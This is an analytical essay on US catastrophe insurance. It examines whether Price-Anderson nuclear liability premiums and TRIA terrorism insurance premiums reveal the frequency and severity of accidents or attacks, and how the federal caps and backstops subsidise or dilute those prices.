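The claim that the Act drew in private insurance needs qualifying. The private insurance layer has grown from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million, but it has shrunk in real terms, since the original $60 million is worth about $670 million in 2024 prices. Creating the pool was an achievement in 1957, when insurers had no experience of reactor accidents. Since then, the growth in private money has come almost entirely from the reactor owners' shared payments.

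Whether victims gain from the Act depends on how much they could collect without it. Suppose the owner has $5 billion of assets and would carry $500 million of insurance without the Act. After the $50 billion accident, victims could recover at most $5.5 billion. Under the Act they get $16.26 billion, nearly three times as much, mostly from the owner's competitors. If the owner had $40 billion of assets, victims would do better without the Act, recovering up to $40.5 billion. The Act leaves victims better off whenever they could reach less than about $15.8 billion of the owner's assets. Many owners hold their reactors in separate subsidiaries, so $5 billion is often the more realistic figure.

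However, this compares the whole Act with having no Act. Congress could have required the insurance and the shared payments without capping what the owner at fault owes. In the $5 billion case, victims would then have collected roughly another $4.8 billion. So the cap favors the owner, even if the Act as a whole benefits victims, and the argument for it has to be that firms would not have built reactors without it. The American Nuclear Society says this of many suppliers. Japan is a partial counterexample, because its law put no limit on an operator's liability and its utilities still built more than fifty reactors. After Fukushima, the Japanese government provided the funds that kept the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power, in business. The company's owners may well have expected something like that, in which case unlimited liability would have deterred them less.

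People living near planned reactors challenged the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The trial judge found that the cap would encourage carelessness. The US Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the utility would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident, and held that assured compensation was a fair substitute for the right to sue without limit. The claim about the utility's loss is true of an accident like Three Mile Island, but it is hard to accept for the $50 billion accident, in which damage outside the plant would be several times the value of almost any reactor.

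### Whether operators police one another

Unlike premiums, shared payments give each reactor owner a reason to worry about badly run plants elsewhere, because every owner pays for an accident anywhere. In the $50 billion example, a company with twenty reactors would owe $3.3 billion even if none of its own were involved. Owners' concern about other plants may be useful because they know far more than an outside insurer about what a badly run plant looks like.

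The pool gives an owner no special reason to look after its own plant, because the owner pays the same share of the cost of an accident there as of one at another company's reactor. Each owner also shares the benefit of any monitoring with all the others. If the owner of a single reactor spent $1 million on inspecting a competitor, it would receive about 1 percent of what the pool saved.

Operators inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams, including staff from other companies, to evaluate each plant. At the time, an owner's shared payment was capped at $5 million per reactor, and the accident had not triggered any. The utilities had more to fear from another accident turning the public and the regulator against the whole industry, and they would have feared that even without the pool.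 The shared payments may have strengthened these inspections after 1988, when the cap rose more than twelvefold, but this would be hard to prove because Chernobyl had happened only two years earlier and safety practice was changing for other reasons.

Even if mutual policing works, it does not give outsiders the information that a premium would. The institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so what operators learn about one another's risks stays within the industry.

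## Estimating reactor risk from nuclear insurance premiums

The premium for the private layer is the only market price on the damage a US reactor accident could do outside the plant. Since the 1970s, researchers have used this premium to estimate how often serious accidents happen, and some have extended the estimate to losses above the cap.

### The estimate of one accident in 400 reactor-years

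The best-known estimate comes from a study of a different problem. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, designed a fund for the NRC that would pay to dismantle reactors after accidents. To price it, they needed to know how often an accident would force an owner to close a reactor for good. They worked backwards from the insurance that utilities already bought, using this formula:

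P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

P is the chance of a major accident per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). R is the premium, N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, and F is the share of claims that come from major accidents. S is the insurer's average payout in a major accident. A adjusts for everything else, such as interest and refunds.

In 1981 the average liability premium at a site with one reactor was $380,000, for a limit of $160 million. The study subtracted 30 percent for expenses and assigned 99 percent of the rest, or $263,000 a year, to major accidents. It assumed that a major accident would cost the insurers between $73 million and $93 million on average. Dividing the $263,000 by these costs gives a frequency between 1 in 277 and 1 in 353 a year.

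The adjustments partly cancel out. Insurers earn interest on premiums before they pay claims, which raised the estimate by nearly a third at 1980 interest rates. But the liability pool returned unused premiums to owners after ten years, which could lower the estimate by up to a third. A similar calculation for insurance on the plants themselves gave estimates between 1 in 307 and 1 in 622. Chernick and colleagues concluded that insurers were basing their rates on a frequency of about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

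The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, sponsored by federal regulators, gave a far lower figure. It traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and put the chance of that happening at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a 90 percent range from five times lower to five times higher. Using that estimate, Chernick and colleagues calculated that even if every melted core cost the insurers the full $160 million, the premium should have been about $12,700, one-thirtieth of what owners paid.

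Trout uses this comparison as evidence that insurers can price catastrophic risks. The 1-in-400 figure, which Trout describes as an estimate of how often a reactor core would be damaged, is actually an estimate of how often insurers expected a large claim. The liability calculation counted any accident that cost insurers $25 million or more, and residents can claim for the cost of evacuating even if little radiation escapes. The Reactor Safety Study counted melted cores, and estimated that most of them would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. The two figures are therefore consistent if expensive accidents that release little radiation are common.

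Chernick and colleagues listed this mismatch as one of four possible explanations for the gap. The others were that the engineers were too optimistic, that the insurers disagreed with them, and that the formula left out something that raised premiums.

### Whether something else explains the premium

The study appeared two years after Three Mile Island and took some of its inputs from that accident. The 99 percent share for major accidents reflects a claims history in which Three Mile Island accounted for about $78 million in payments and reserves, while all other reactor accidents together accounted for less than $350,000. The $25 million threshold for a major accident is the size of the Three Mile Island settlement.

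The Three Mile Island accident does not seem to have raised the premium much. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) reproduces the prices that insurers charged in 1973. The first million dollars of cover on a typical reactor cost $32,500, and the price fell in steps to $1,000 per million for cover between $40 million and the limit of $95 million. The whole policy cost $250,000, a rate on line of 0.26 percent, compared with 0.24 percent for the 1981 policy. Putting the 1973 premium into the 1981 formula, with the same threshold for a major accident, gives a frequency between 1 in 300 and 1 in 350.

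Herbert Denenberg, a Pennsylvania insurance regulator, interpreted the same prices differently. In his 1973 testimony at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant, he considered only the top layer of the policy. Expenses took 42 percent of each premium, which left $580 to cover losses for each million dollars of coverage, so he inferred that an accident large enough to reach that layer would happen about once in 1,700 reactor-years. His estimate is about a fifth of the one the 1981 formula gives for the same policy.

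Most of the difference comes from small claims. Taken literally, the 1973 prices implied that accidents costing $25 million or more accounted for only about half of expected claims. If insurers believed this, the 1981 estimate should fall by half, to about 1 in 800. But the prices for the lower layers also implied a claim of around $1 million or more every 53 reactor-years, or about ten by 1981, and insurers had paid one. Chernick and colleagues rejected Denenberg's method, arguing that every owner had to buy the whole policy, so insurers had no particular reason to price each layer correctly.

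A more serious difficulty is that insurers had a minimum price. According to Wood, the general manager of the nuclear pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The top layers cost that much, so Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 is just the minimum price minus expenses. The layers between $40 million and $95 million all cost the same, although an accident that reaches $95 million must be rarer than one that reaches $40 million.

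The minimum affects the 1981 estimate as well. Even if the insurers had fully accepted the Reactor Safety Study and expected almost no accidents, they would still have charged at least $160,000 for a $160 million policy. The formula would have converted that premium into an accident frequency between 1 in 660 and 1 in 840. The actual premium was more than twice the minimum, so the insurers probably thought the risk was higher than the study's estimate, but the premium can't show how much higher.

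Chernick and colleagues assumed that insurers charged nothing extra for bearing the risk. They pointed out that a total loss on both liability and property cover would have cost $460 million in 1980, half of it paid by foreign reinsurers. The rest was about 4 percent of one year's profits for the American insurers they studied. This is a good reason to think insurers didn't need much extra, but the pool manager's statement suggests that they charged it anyway.

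### What the accident record supports

Trout's claim that the insurers' figure proved more accurate than the engineers' relies on a 1992 NRC review, *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents*. Because accidents are too rare to show a trend, the review took near misses at real plants, estimated the chance that each would have gone on to damage the core, and added up these chances for each year. Those estimates come from engineering models, so the review is not a clean test of insurers against engineers.

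Reviews of this kind can disagree widely. According to an NRC (1983) letter, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations claimed that an earlier review by Oak Ridge National Laboratory had overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of thirty. The institute's own figure was probably too low, since it included reactor-years up to 1982 but no near misses after 1979, and gave credit for safety improvements that had not yet been tested. Even so, a factor of thirty is most of the fiftyfold gap between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000.

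By early 1981, according to Chernick and colleagues, American light-water reactors (the standard type) had run for 517 reactor-years, with one accident that ended a reactor's life. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate implied that the chance of a melted core by then was under 3 percent, or about 12 percent at the top of its range, 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. The early record therefore favours the insurers, but it is not independent evidence for their estimate. The larger reactors had run for 416 reactor-years with that one accident, so an insurer who simply looked at this record would have arrived at almost exactly 1 in 400.

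But the United States has since added more than 4,000 reactor-years, with roughly a hundred reactors running in most years, without another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. If the risk were 1 in 400 per reactor-year, about ten such accidents would have been expected, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 20,000. Reactors may have become much safer after 1979, in which case the insurers' figure could have been right for its time, or the figure may always have been too high. The whole record, one accident in over 4,500 reactor-years, is much closer to the top of the Reactor Safety Study's range than to 1 in 400.

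### The same estimate with today's premiums

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC. The average for all sites was about $1.5 million. A second or third reactor costs less to insure than the first because it shares the same $500 million limit.

Dividing the average site premium by the limit gives a rate on line of 0.3 percent, or 1 in 333 site-years. For a single reactor, the rate is 0.22 percent, or 1 in 455. Deducting 30 percent for expenses, as in the 1981 study, lowers the single-reactor figure to 1 in 650. These are upper bounds on the annual chance of an accident that uses up the full policy limit.

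Engineers' estimates of the risk are far lower. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency set a target of less than one severe core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and owners' analyses of American reactors generally fall below that. For a reactor at the target, expected claims would be $50,000 a year even if every such accident exhausted the policy, which is less than 5 percent of the single-reactor premium. The rest of the premium must cover something other than these expected claims, unless insurers think the engineers' estimates are too low by a factor of more than ten.

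The price history makes it more likely that most of the rest is loading. The rate on line was 0.26 percent in 1973, 0.24 percent in 1981 and 0.22 percent in 2025, for limits that are broadly similar after inflation. That period included Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and thousands of reactor-years without a serious accident in the United States. A rate this stable fits a price that mainly pays for setting aside capital, because an insurer pricing mainly on accident frequency would surely have changed it more. If the old minimum of $1,000 per million still applied, it would account for $500,000 of today's $1.1 million premium.

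One known premium increase also had little to do with how reactors were running. American Nuclear Insurers raised premiums by 30 percent after the attacks of September 2001, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The attacks may have made insurers more worried about sabotage, but they also used up a great deal of insurers' capital.

The premium is therefore consistent with an accident reaching $500 million as often as once in 1,000 reactor-years or as rarely as once in 100,000. Engineers' estimates differ within that range, so the premium does little to settle their disagreement.

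Refunds make even the upper bound uncertain. The insurers' account, *Price-Anderson Act*, reported that the pools had returned 73 percent of an early group of premiums, or $9.7 million of $12.7 million. Anyone using a published premium needs to know how much of it will be refunded.

### How insurers distinguish between plants

Even if the level of premiums reveals little, differences between them might indicate how much damage an accident would do at each plant, but they have little to do with how well the owner runs it. In 1981 liability premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000. Most of the variation came from the size of the reactor and from the population and property around it, according to Chernick and colleagues, who relied on an earlier description of the pool's rating method.

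The accident frequency implied by the most expensive policy depends on the assumed payout. With an average payout of $73 million, its premium implies an accident every 140 reactor-years. But if the plant was near a city, a major accident there would probably have used up the full $160 million. The premium would then imply an accident every 308 reactor-years, about the same as for an average plant.

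American Nuclear Insurers can now charge plants according to how well they are run. Its engineers inspect each site and set an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Using data from a 2022 study by J. E. Gudgel, Trout reports that the factor correlates with NRC reports on the plants and with a normally private safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

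This is the best evidence that nuclear premiums contain information about particular plants. The correlation would not appear if the insurer charged every owner the same rate or set surcharges carelessly. But the evidence is weaker because the insurer's engineers can read the NRC's reports before they set the factor. The three sets of inspectors may also agree because they all look at the same things, such as maintenance and training. Nobody can check the scores against serious accidents, since there have been none in the United States for more than forty years.

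The factor could still be useful to an owner. A 20 percent surcharge on a $1.1 million premium would cost $220,000 a year, which is not much for a nuclear plant, but a manager would have to explain it. Trout notes that the insurer also shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the owner. Outsiders learn less from the factor because the NRC publishes average premiums, which don't show which sites pay a surcharge.

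### Estimating the value of the liability cap

Estimating the subsidy from the liability cap means estimating the cost of insuring losses above the cap, which depends on how large the worst accidents are. Capped premiums don't reveal that, so every estimate needs a second source of information.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a log-logistic curve to the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. The curve gives the chance of a loss larger than x as 1 / (1 + (x/a)^b), where a sets the scale of losses and b sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. Because the curve has only two parameters, the premiums and the worst-case probability are enough to determine it. Dubin and Rothwell then used it to calculate expected losses above the liability cap, and estimated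 a subsidy of $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on the earlier article, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and so overstated the subsidy by a factor of between four and ten. The correction reduces the figure for the years before 1982 to between $6 million and $15 million. Misreading what owners paid for the first $160 million of cover had thus added at least $45 million a year to the estimated cost of losses above $560 million.

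Federal agencies have produced estimates both above and below this range. A 1975 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the extra insurance an owner would need without the cap would cost between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor a year, in 2001 dollars, according to NIRS. The Energy Information Administration estimated the subsidy at about $30 million in 1991 dollars, according to Grist, an environmental news site.

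The last column of the table shows how often a very large accident would have to happen to justify these figures. It assumes that the subsidy equals the expected loss above the cap, and that all of this loss comes from accidents costing $50 billion more than the cap.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor-year | Implied frequency of such an accident |
|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office | $0.32–0.40 million | 1 in 124,000 to 1 in 158,000 |
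| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $60 million | 1 in 830 |
| The same, as corrected by Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $6–15 million | 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 8,300 |
| Energy Information Administration | $30 million | 1 in 1,700 |

The original figure from Dubin and Rothwell, 1 in 830, is hard to believe because it implies that the United States should have had about five such accidents by now. The corrected range is compatible with the record, but its upper end implies a $50 billion accident about as often as the country has had an accident like Three Mile Island. Private insurers would have charged more than the expected loss, so a subsidy measured by their prices would imply fewer accidents than the table shows. If they charged twice the expected loss, each frequency would fall by half.

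The shape of the curve matters even more than these adjustments. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that costs more than $500 million, and no accident costs more than $200 billion. The expected loss above today's $16.26 billion cap is about $125,000 per reactor-year if a loss ten times as large is ten times rarer, $1.4 million if it is only about three times rarer, and $12,500 if it is about thirty times rarer. The private insurer's expected claims would be the same in all three cases.

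Dubin and Rothwell took the upper end of their curve from the NRC's estimate of the worst case. The NRC was also responsible for the Reactor Safety Study, which premiums were supposed to be able to check. Premiums gave no independent evidence about severity, and an error in the worst-case probability would have directly distorted the subsidy estimate.

Rothwell later concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy", in an article quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. As the blog summarises his argument, he compares the Act with having no Act at all, under which victims could often collect less. Dubin and Rothwell's figure measures the cost of covering losses above the cap. Victims would have borne part of those losses even without the Act, so both conclusions can be right.

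## Terrorism insurance under TRIA and what its premiums show

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them about $59 billion in 2024 prices, of which reinsurers paid about two-thirds. The Federal Insurance Office, the part of the US Treasury that helps run TRIA, gives these figures in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers had not noticed that they were charging far too little for the risk, because no earlier attack had produced claims on that scale.

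Insurers and reinsurers then realised that they lacked the data to price terrorism reliably, and many either raised premiums steeply or excluded it altogether, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). Developers of new buildings and employers with many workers in one place were hit hardest and had to buy expensive separate policies. Congress passed TRIA in 2002 as a three-year measure, to share losses with insurers while they rebuilt their capital and learned to model the risk. It has extended the programme four times, most recently to the end of 2027.

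Private nuclear cover stops at $500 million, but under TRIA private insurers bear part of almost every loss up to $100 billion. Terrorism premiums could therefore contain more information about very large losses than nuclear premiums do, if insurers price the part they bear.

### How the programme divides a loss

Any insurer that sells commercial property or liability cover must offer terrorism cover on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. Customers can refuse it, except in workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, where state laws do not let insurers exclude terrorism. TRIA does not set the price of the cover. It also does not charge insurers for the government's share, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) points out, so the federal layer has no price before an attack.

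The programme pays only for attacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attack must be violent or dangerous, be intended to coerce the American public or influence the government, and cause more than $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses. The Secretary cannot certify an act that is part of a declared war, except for workers' compensation claims, and no court can review the decision. No Secretary has ever certified an attack, so the rest of the programme has never been used.

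After a certified attack, the Treasury pays nothing until the industry's insured losses for the year exceed a trigger of $200 million. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's earned premiums in the lines TRIA covers. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent. Neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for insured losses beyond $100 billion in a year, counting private and federal payments together.

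Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion of eligible premiums last year and a certified attack leads to $1.4 billion in claims against it. Its deductible is $400 million. It pays $200 million of the remaining $1 billion, and the Treasury pays $800 million. The insurer pays $600 million in total, or 43 percent of the loss.

The Treasury then gets its money back through recoupment, a surcharge on commercial policies. If no other insurer lost anything, the Treasury would have to collect 140 percent of what it had paid, or $1.12 billion. All buyers of the covered kinds of insurance pay the surcharge, including those who declined terrorism cover. The insurer in the example has about 0.6 percent of a market worth $327 billion a year, so its customers would pay only about $7 million of the $1.12 billion. The Treasury can vary the surcharge by line of insurance and by area, but sets it only after the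 attack.

In 2026, recoupment is compulsory only while the industry's own payments are below $58.7 billion, a figure based on the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over three years. If an attack caused $90 billion in insured losses and the affected insurers' deductibles added up to $15 billion, the Treasury would pay $60 billion and private insurers $30 billion. The compulsory surcharge would be 140 percent of the gap between $30 billion and $58.7 billion, or about $40 billion, which would leave taxpayers almost $20 billion short. The Secretary could choose to collect more through a surcharge of at most 3 percent, which on 2025 premiums is just under $10 billion a year. Taxpayers can lose money only if insured losses exceed $58.7 billion. For smaller losses, the government in effect lends the money, and commercial policyholders repay it through the surcharge.

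The deductible also makes the private share depend on who sold the policy. If the insurer in the example had $8 billion of eligible premiums, its deductible would be $1.6 billion and it would bear the whole $1.4 billion itself. Captives, which are insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks, collect little premium and so have small deductibles. A captive with $20 million of eligible premiums that lost $500 million would pay about $103 million, or 21 percent. Three insurers can therefore have different expected costs for the same building, even if they agree on the chance of an attack. Anyone inferring that chance from a premium would need to know the seller's deductible and how much of it other claims from the same attack would use up.

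### A modelled attack on Ashburn

The Treasury asks insurers each year what a hypothetical attack would cost them. The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, which also disrupted the cloud services they support. Insurers reported losses of $14.6 billion under this scenario. The Federal Insurance Office gives the results separately for three kinds of insurer, and the table shows their combined total.

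| Who pays at first | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | $4.99 billion | 34.3% |
| Reinsurers, within insurers' deductibles | $3.52 billion | 24.2% |
| Insurers, above their deductibles | $0.64 billion | 4.4% |
| Reinsurers, above insurers' deductibles | $0.58 billion | 4.0% |
| The Treasury | $4.85 billion | 33.2% |

The Treasury would recover 140 percent of its payment, so policyholders would eventually pay about $6.8 billion, or 2 percent of one year's premiums.

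Private insurers and reinsurers bear two-thirds of this loss, much more than the 20 percent that people often associate with TRIA, because most of the damage falls within the deductibles. A premium for an attack of this size should therefore still reflect most of its expected cost. Dilution becomes severe only when losses are many times the deductible.

The Treasury would pay 48 percent of the captives' losses but 26 percent of the larger American insurers' losses. The gap was wider in the previous year's scenario, an attack on Newark, New Jersey, in which the Treasury paid $276 million of the captives' $408 million in losses and none of the larger American insurers' $560 million, which fell entirely within their deductibles.

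These estimates leave out small insurers and all liability claims. Liability claims made up about 12 percent of insured losses in 2001, by one industry estimate. Almost nine-tenths of the Ashburn losses were cyber losses, which insurers find especially hard to estimate, so reporting the total to decimal places overstates its precision.

### What insurers charge

Insurers usually include terrorism cover in a policy that also covers fire, storms and other risks. TRIA requires them to tell the customer how much of the premium is for terrorism. This gives outsiders a separate price for a catastrophic risk, which they lack in most other markets.

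Terrorism cover is inexpensive. Where insurers charged for it, the charge averaged between 2.3 and 2.8 percent of the whole premium from 2023 to 2025. Policies that account for about 31 percent of premium carried no terrorism charge. The Federal Insurance Office describes this figure once as a share of insurers and once as a share of policies measured by premium. The second description is correct because the underlying data are shares of premium. The proportion of companies that give the cover away could be quite different.

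A charge of zero for terrorism cover, which was also standard before 2001, is hard to interpret. The insurer may think the risk is too small to bill for, which would be reasonable for a rural warehouse. Or it may have included the cost in the price of the fire cover, or decided to absorb it to keep a customer.

When insurers do charge for terrorism cover, the average charge is a suspiciously steady share of the premium. In earlier reports it was between 2.6 and 3.0 percent for 2019 to 2021, and between 2.4 and 3.0 percent for 2021 to 2023. An insurer that adds a customary 2 or 3 percent to each bill will charge more for terrorism whenever the price of storm cover rises, even if the terrorism risk hasn't changed. Total US property and casualty premiums grew by about 10 percent a year for three years up to 2024, so this effect could be large.

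The average is steady, but terrorism premiums for particular kinds of insurance change sharply from year to year. Those for "other liability", a broad class of business liability cover, rose from $445 million in 2024 to $1,141 million in 2025, while those for fire insurance fell from $356 million to $189 million. Total premiums in both classes barely changed. Insurers probably changed how they divide or report their premiums, since a change in the terrorist threat is unlikely to more than double the danger to a firm's liability policy and halve the danger to its building in the same year.

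### Standalone policies

Some customers buy a standalone policy, which covers only terrorism. They tend to be organisations that insurers think are at higher risk, or whose main property insurer excludes terrorism or charges too much for it. The table shows 2025 premiums per $1 million of cover for TRIA-backed standalone policies.

| Seller | Embedded | Standalone |
|---|---|---|
| Larger American insurers | $20 | $484 |
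| Foreign specialist insurers | $112 | $252 |
| Captives | $565 | $892 |
| All | $27 | $554 |

The average standalone policy costs about twenty times as much per dollar of cover as embedded insurance. The Federal Insurance Office concludes that standalone buyers are probably more exposed to attack. The price gap is good evidence that terrorism prices reflect some information about risk, because a uniform surcharge would not produce it. But part of the gap must be the fixed cost of writing a separate policy. Captives also account for 71 percent of the standalone premium, and a captive's price is what a company charges itself, so the $554 standalone average is a poor measure of the market price.

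The larger American insurers' figures give a rate on line of 0.002 percent for embedded cover and 0.048 percent for standalone cover. These rates imply a yearly chance of losing the whole limit of at most about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,100, respectively. But an insurer that expects to be far above its deductible bears only a fifth of the loss, and would charge a fifth as much for the same risk. The bounds then rise to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 410. An outsider can't tell which reading is closer, so the federal share alone adds as much as fivefold uncertainty, on top of any from the loading.

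The prices also change in ways that don't seem to reflect news about terrorism. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign specialist insurers' price for embedded cover fell from $338 to $112 per $1 million, while their price for standalone cover rose from $198 to $252. The mix of customers probably changed from year to year.

Some insurers also sell standalone "non-certified" policies outside the programme. These pay whether or not the Secretary certifies an attack, and the Treasury reimburses none of the losses. Their premiums are the closest thing to a price for terrorism cover without a backstop. In 2025 the larger American insurers charged an average of $41,629 for such a policy and $18,025 for one inside the programme, a ratio of 2.3. Foreign specialists charged $31,904 and $12,227, a ratio of 2.6. These ratios are about what one would expect if the federal share removed a little over half of insurers'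 expected claims.

The Treasury does not collect the limits of the non-certified policies. The higher prices could be for larger amounts of cover, and the Federal Insurance Office says it can't tell whether they are. Collecting the limits from insurers would make this comparison far more useful.

### Differences between places and buyers

Terrorism coverage makes up 1 to 1.5 percent of the premium in the states where its share is lowest and 3 percent or more where it is highest. The differences are clearest in workers' compensation, where terrorism coverage, when insurers charge for it, makes up 19.0 percent of the premium in the District of Columbia and 0.3 percent in Vermont.

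Insurers base these rates at least partly on models of where an attack would do the most harm, and it makes sense that Washington ranks far above Vermont. But the ratio of more than sixty probably overstates the difference. Many people in Washington work in offices, where ordinary injuries are rare and the rest of the premium is low, so the same terrorism charge would be a larger percentage of the premium there than in a state with more farms and building sites.

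Places of worship pay more for terrorism cover than other buyers, about 3.6 percent of premium against 2.2 percent overall when both averages include free cover. They also buy it more often. The Treasury suggests that the higher take-up might explain the higher cost. It seems at least as likely that both are higher because insurers and congregations think places of worship are more likely to be targets.

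Premiums probably rank risks at least roughly, but they are a much less clear guide to the overall level of danger, because an insurer can judge that one city is ten times riskier than another without a good idea of how often attacks will happen.

### Attacks that most policies exclude

The worst terrorist attacks that modellers consider are nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological. One modelling firm's estimates of insured losses from such attacks reach $625 billion, more than six times the programme's $100 billion cap. If all of that loss were insured and the Treasury divided the $100 billion in proportion to claims, claimants would get 16 cents for each dollar.

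Much of the loss from the worst terrorist attacks would be uninsured. TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on the same terms as the rest of the policy, so an insurer that excludes radioactive contamination from any cause can exclude it when terrorists are responsible. Most insurers exclude such risks to some extent. An ordinary property premium therefore includes little or no charge for the most damaging attacks.

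There are two legal exceptions. Workers' compensation must cover every kind of attack, with no limit on what it pays per event. Some states also require fire policies to cover fires regardless of cause. The workers' compensation charge is therefore the only widely available premium that should include the most extreme attacks, and it reflects only harm to employees, not buildings or bystanders.

The effect of the federal share is also best documented for workers' compensation premiums. The organisation that prepares rates for most states told the Treasury that it takes the programme into account, so the rates would probably be higher without TRIA. Aon, an insurance broker, adds that property insurers can avoid covering these attacks by charging more than customers will accept, while workers' compensation insurers can avoid them only by leaving the business.

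Cover for unconventional attacks is available elsewhere. Every group of insurers reported some, with captives and foreign specialists reporting the most, and the broker Marsh says that several insurers now sell standalone policies for it. But reinsurers provide little support for this cover, particularly in the centres of large cities, so the nationwide figures probably overstate how much is available where an attack would be worst.

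### Why the price is low

In a May 2026 letter to the Treasury, Aon wrote that the programme had cut the price of property terrorism cover by about 80 percent since it began and had raised take-up by about 130 percent. Aon makes money arranging insurance and wants Congress to renew TRIA unchanged, so it has an interest in these numbers. The take-up claim fits the Treasury's data, in which the share of policies with terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003 to about 60 percent by 2006.

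Prices may also have fallen as claimed, but the programme can't be the whole cause. The federal share always removes less than 80 percent of an insurer's expected claims, because the insurer pays its deductible first. In the $1.4 billion example it removes 57 percent. If the same insurer lost $4 billion, it would pay $1.12 billion, a reduction of 72 percent. In the Ashburn scenario the reduction across the industry was a third. The federal share could lower the loading by more than this, since insurers need less capital if their worst losses are smaller, but that effect is hard to measure. Any price fall measured from 2002 also starts from a time when insurers were short of capital and feared another attack within months.

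Prices are also low because insurers have had few losses. Insurers other than captives have collected about $64 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003, and no attack has ever qualified for the programme. After more than twenty years with so few losses, an insurer that charges more will lose business to one that doesn't.

The $64 billion comes to $2.8 billion a year, enough to pay for an attack on the scale of 2001 about once every 21 years. If half the premium goes on costs and profit, it would pay for one every 42 years, or every 28 years if the Treasury also met a third of the loss, as in the Ashburn scenario. These calculations ignore interest and inflation and treat every attack as the same size. As a rough check, they still show that insurers' total income from terrorism cover isn't absurdly small next to the one catastrophe on record, even though a charge of 2.5 percent may look low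 to a customer reading a bill.

Competition also affects premiums. Brokers described the property insurance market of 2025 and 2026 as favourable to buyers, and some reinsurance prices for natural catastrophes had fallen by more than 10 percent. Reinsurers have also become much more willing to cover conventional terrorism. The Treasury put total reinsurance capacity for terrorism at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2005. By 2023, insurers other than captives reported buying $76.6 billion of reinsurance cover for a single attack. The two figures come from different methods, but the increase is far too large for that to explain it.

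About 69 percent of this reinsurance, again leaving out captives, covers losses above insurers' deductibles, where the insurer owes 20 percent. Reinsurers therefore quote prices for a slice of the largest losses, and an outsider could use those prices to estimate a price for the whole layer. They seem to be the most informative prices in the system, but they are private. The Treasury asks insurers how much reinsurance they bought and where it starts to pay, but its report gives no prices for it.

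These causes would be easier to separate if the programme had varied more. It has covered the whole country since 2002, so there is no comparison group. The one useful change came between 2015 and 2020, when Congress cut the federal share of losses above insurers' deductibles from 85 to 80 percent and doubled the trigger. This raised insurers' share of those losses by a third, from 15 to 20 percent. If prices closely followed the expected cost of very large attacks, they should have risen noticeably. But the Federal Insurance Office describes prices as consistent over the past decade and saw no disruption from the change.

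One explanation is that losses above the deductible make up only a small part of what insurers charge for. Another is that insurers charge a conventional percentage and don't recalculate it when their exposure changes. Falling reinsurance prices could also have hidden a modest rise, so I would not put much weight on the difference. Under any of these explanations, the published premium is a poor guide to the largest attacks.

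### Whether private cover would return without the programme

The programme has lapsed once, for 12 days, after Congress failed to renew it before the end of 2014. A new law restored it in January 2015. Such a short gap reveals almost nothing about prices, particularly since insurers had good reason to expect a renewal within weeks.

Insurers' actions before TRIA's expiry dates are more informative. According to a coalition of insurance buyers, some policies renewed in past cycles had "springing exclusions", which would cancel the terrorism cover if TRIA expired during the policy's term. One insurers' association warned in May 2026 that its members would start excluding terrorism from policies beginning after January 1, 2027, unless Congress acted. These insurers planned to withdraw the cover rather than charge more for it. If they would permanently refuse to sell it without TRIA, the programme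 has not displaced an informative private price.

But an insurer gives up very little by writing a conditional exclusion when everyone expects Congress to renew, so the exclusion doesn't show what the same insurer would do in the third year of a permanent expiry, with customers and their banks asking for cover. Sales of non-certified policies suggest that some cover would return. Insurers sold 3,865 of these policies in 2025 for about $212 million. The larger American insurers now earn two-thirds of their standalone terrorism premium from policies without federal backing, up from 45 percent in 2023. The non-certified market is still small beside the roughly $4.7 billion of terrorism premium inside the programme, and its policies may mostly have moderate limits that an insurer can afford to pay in full.

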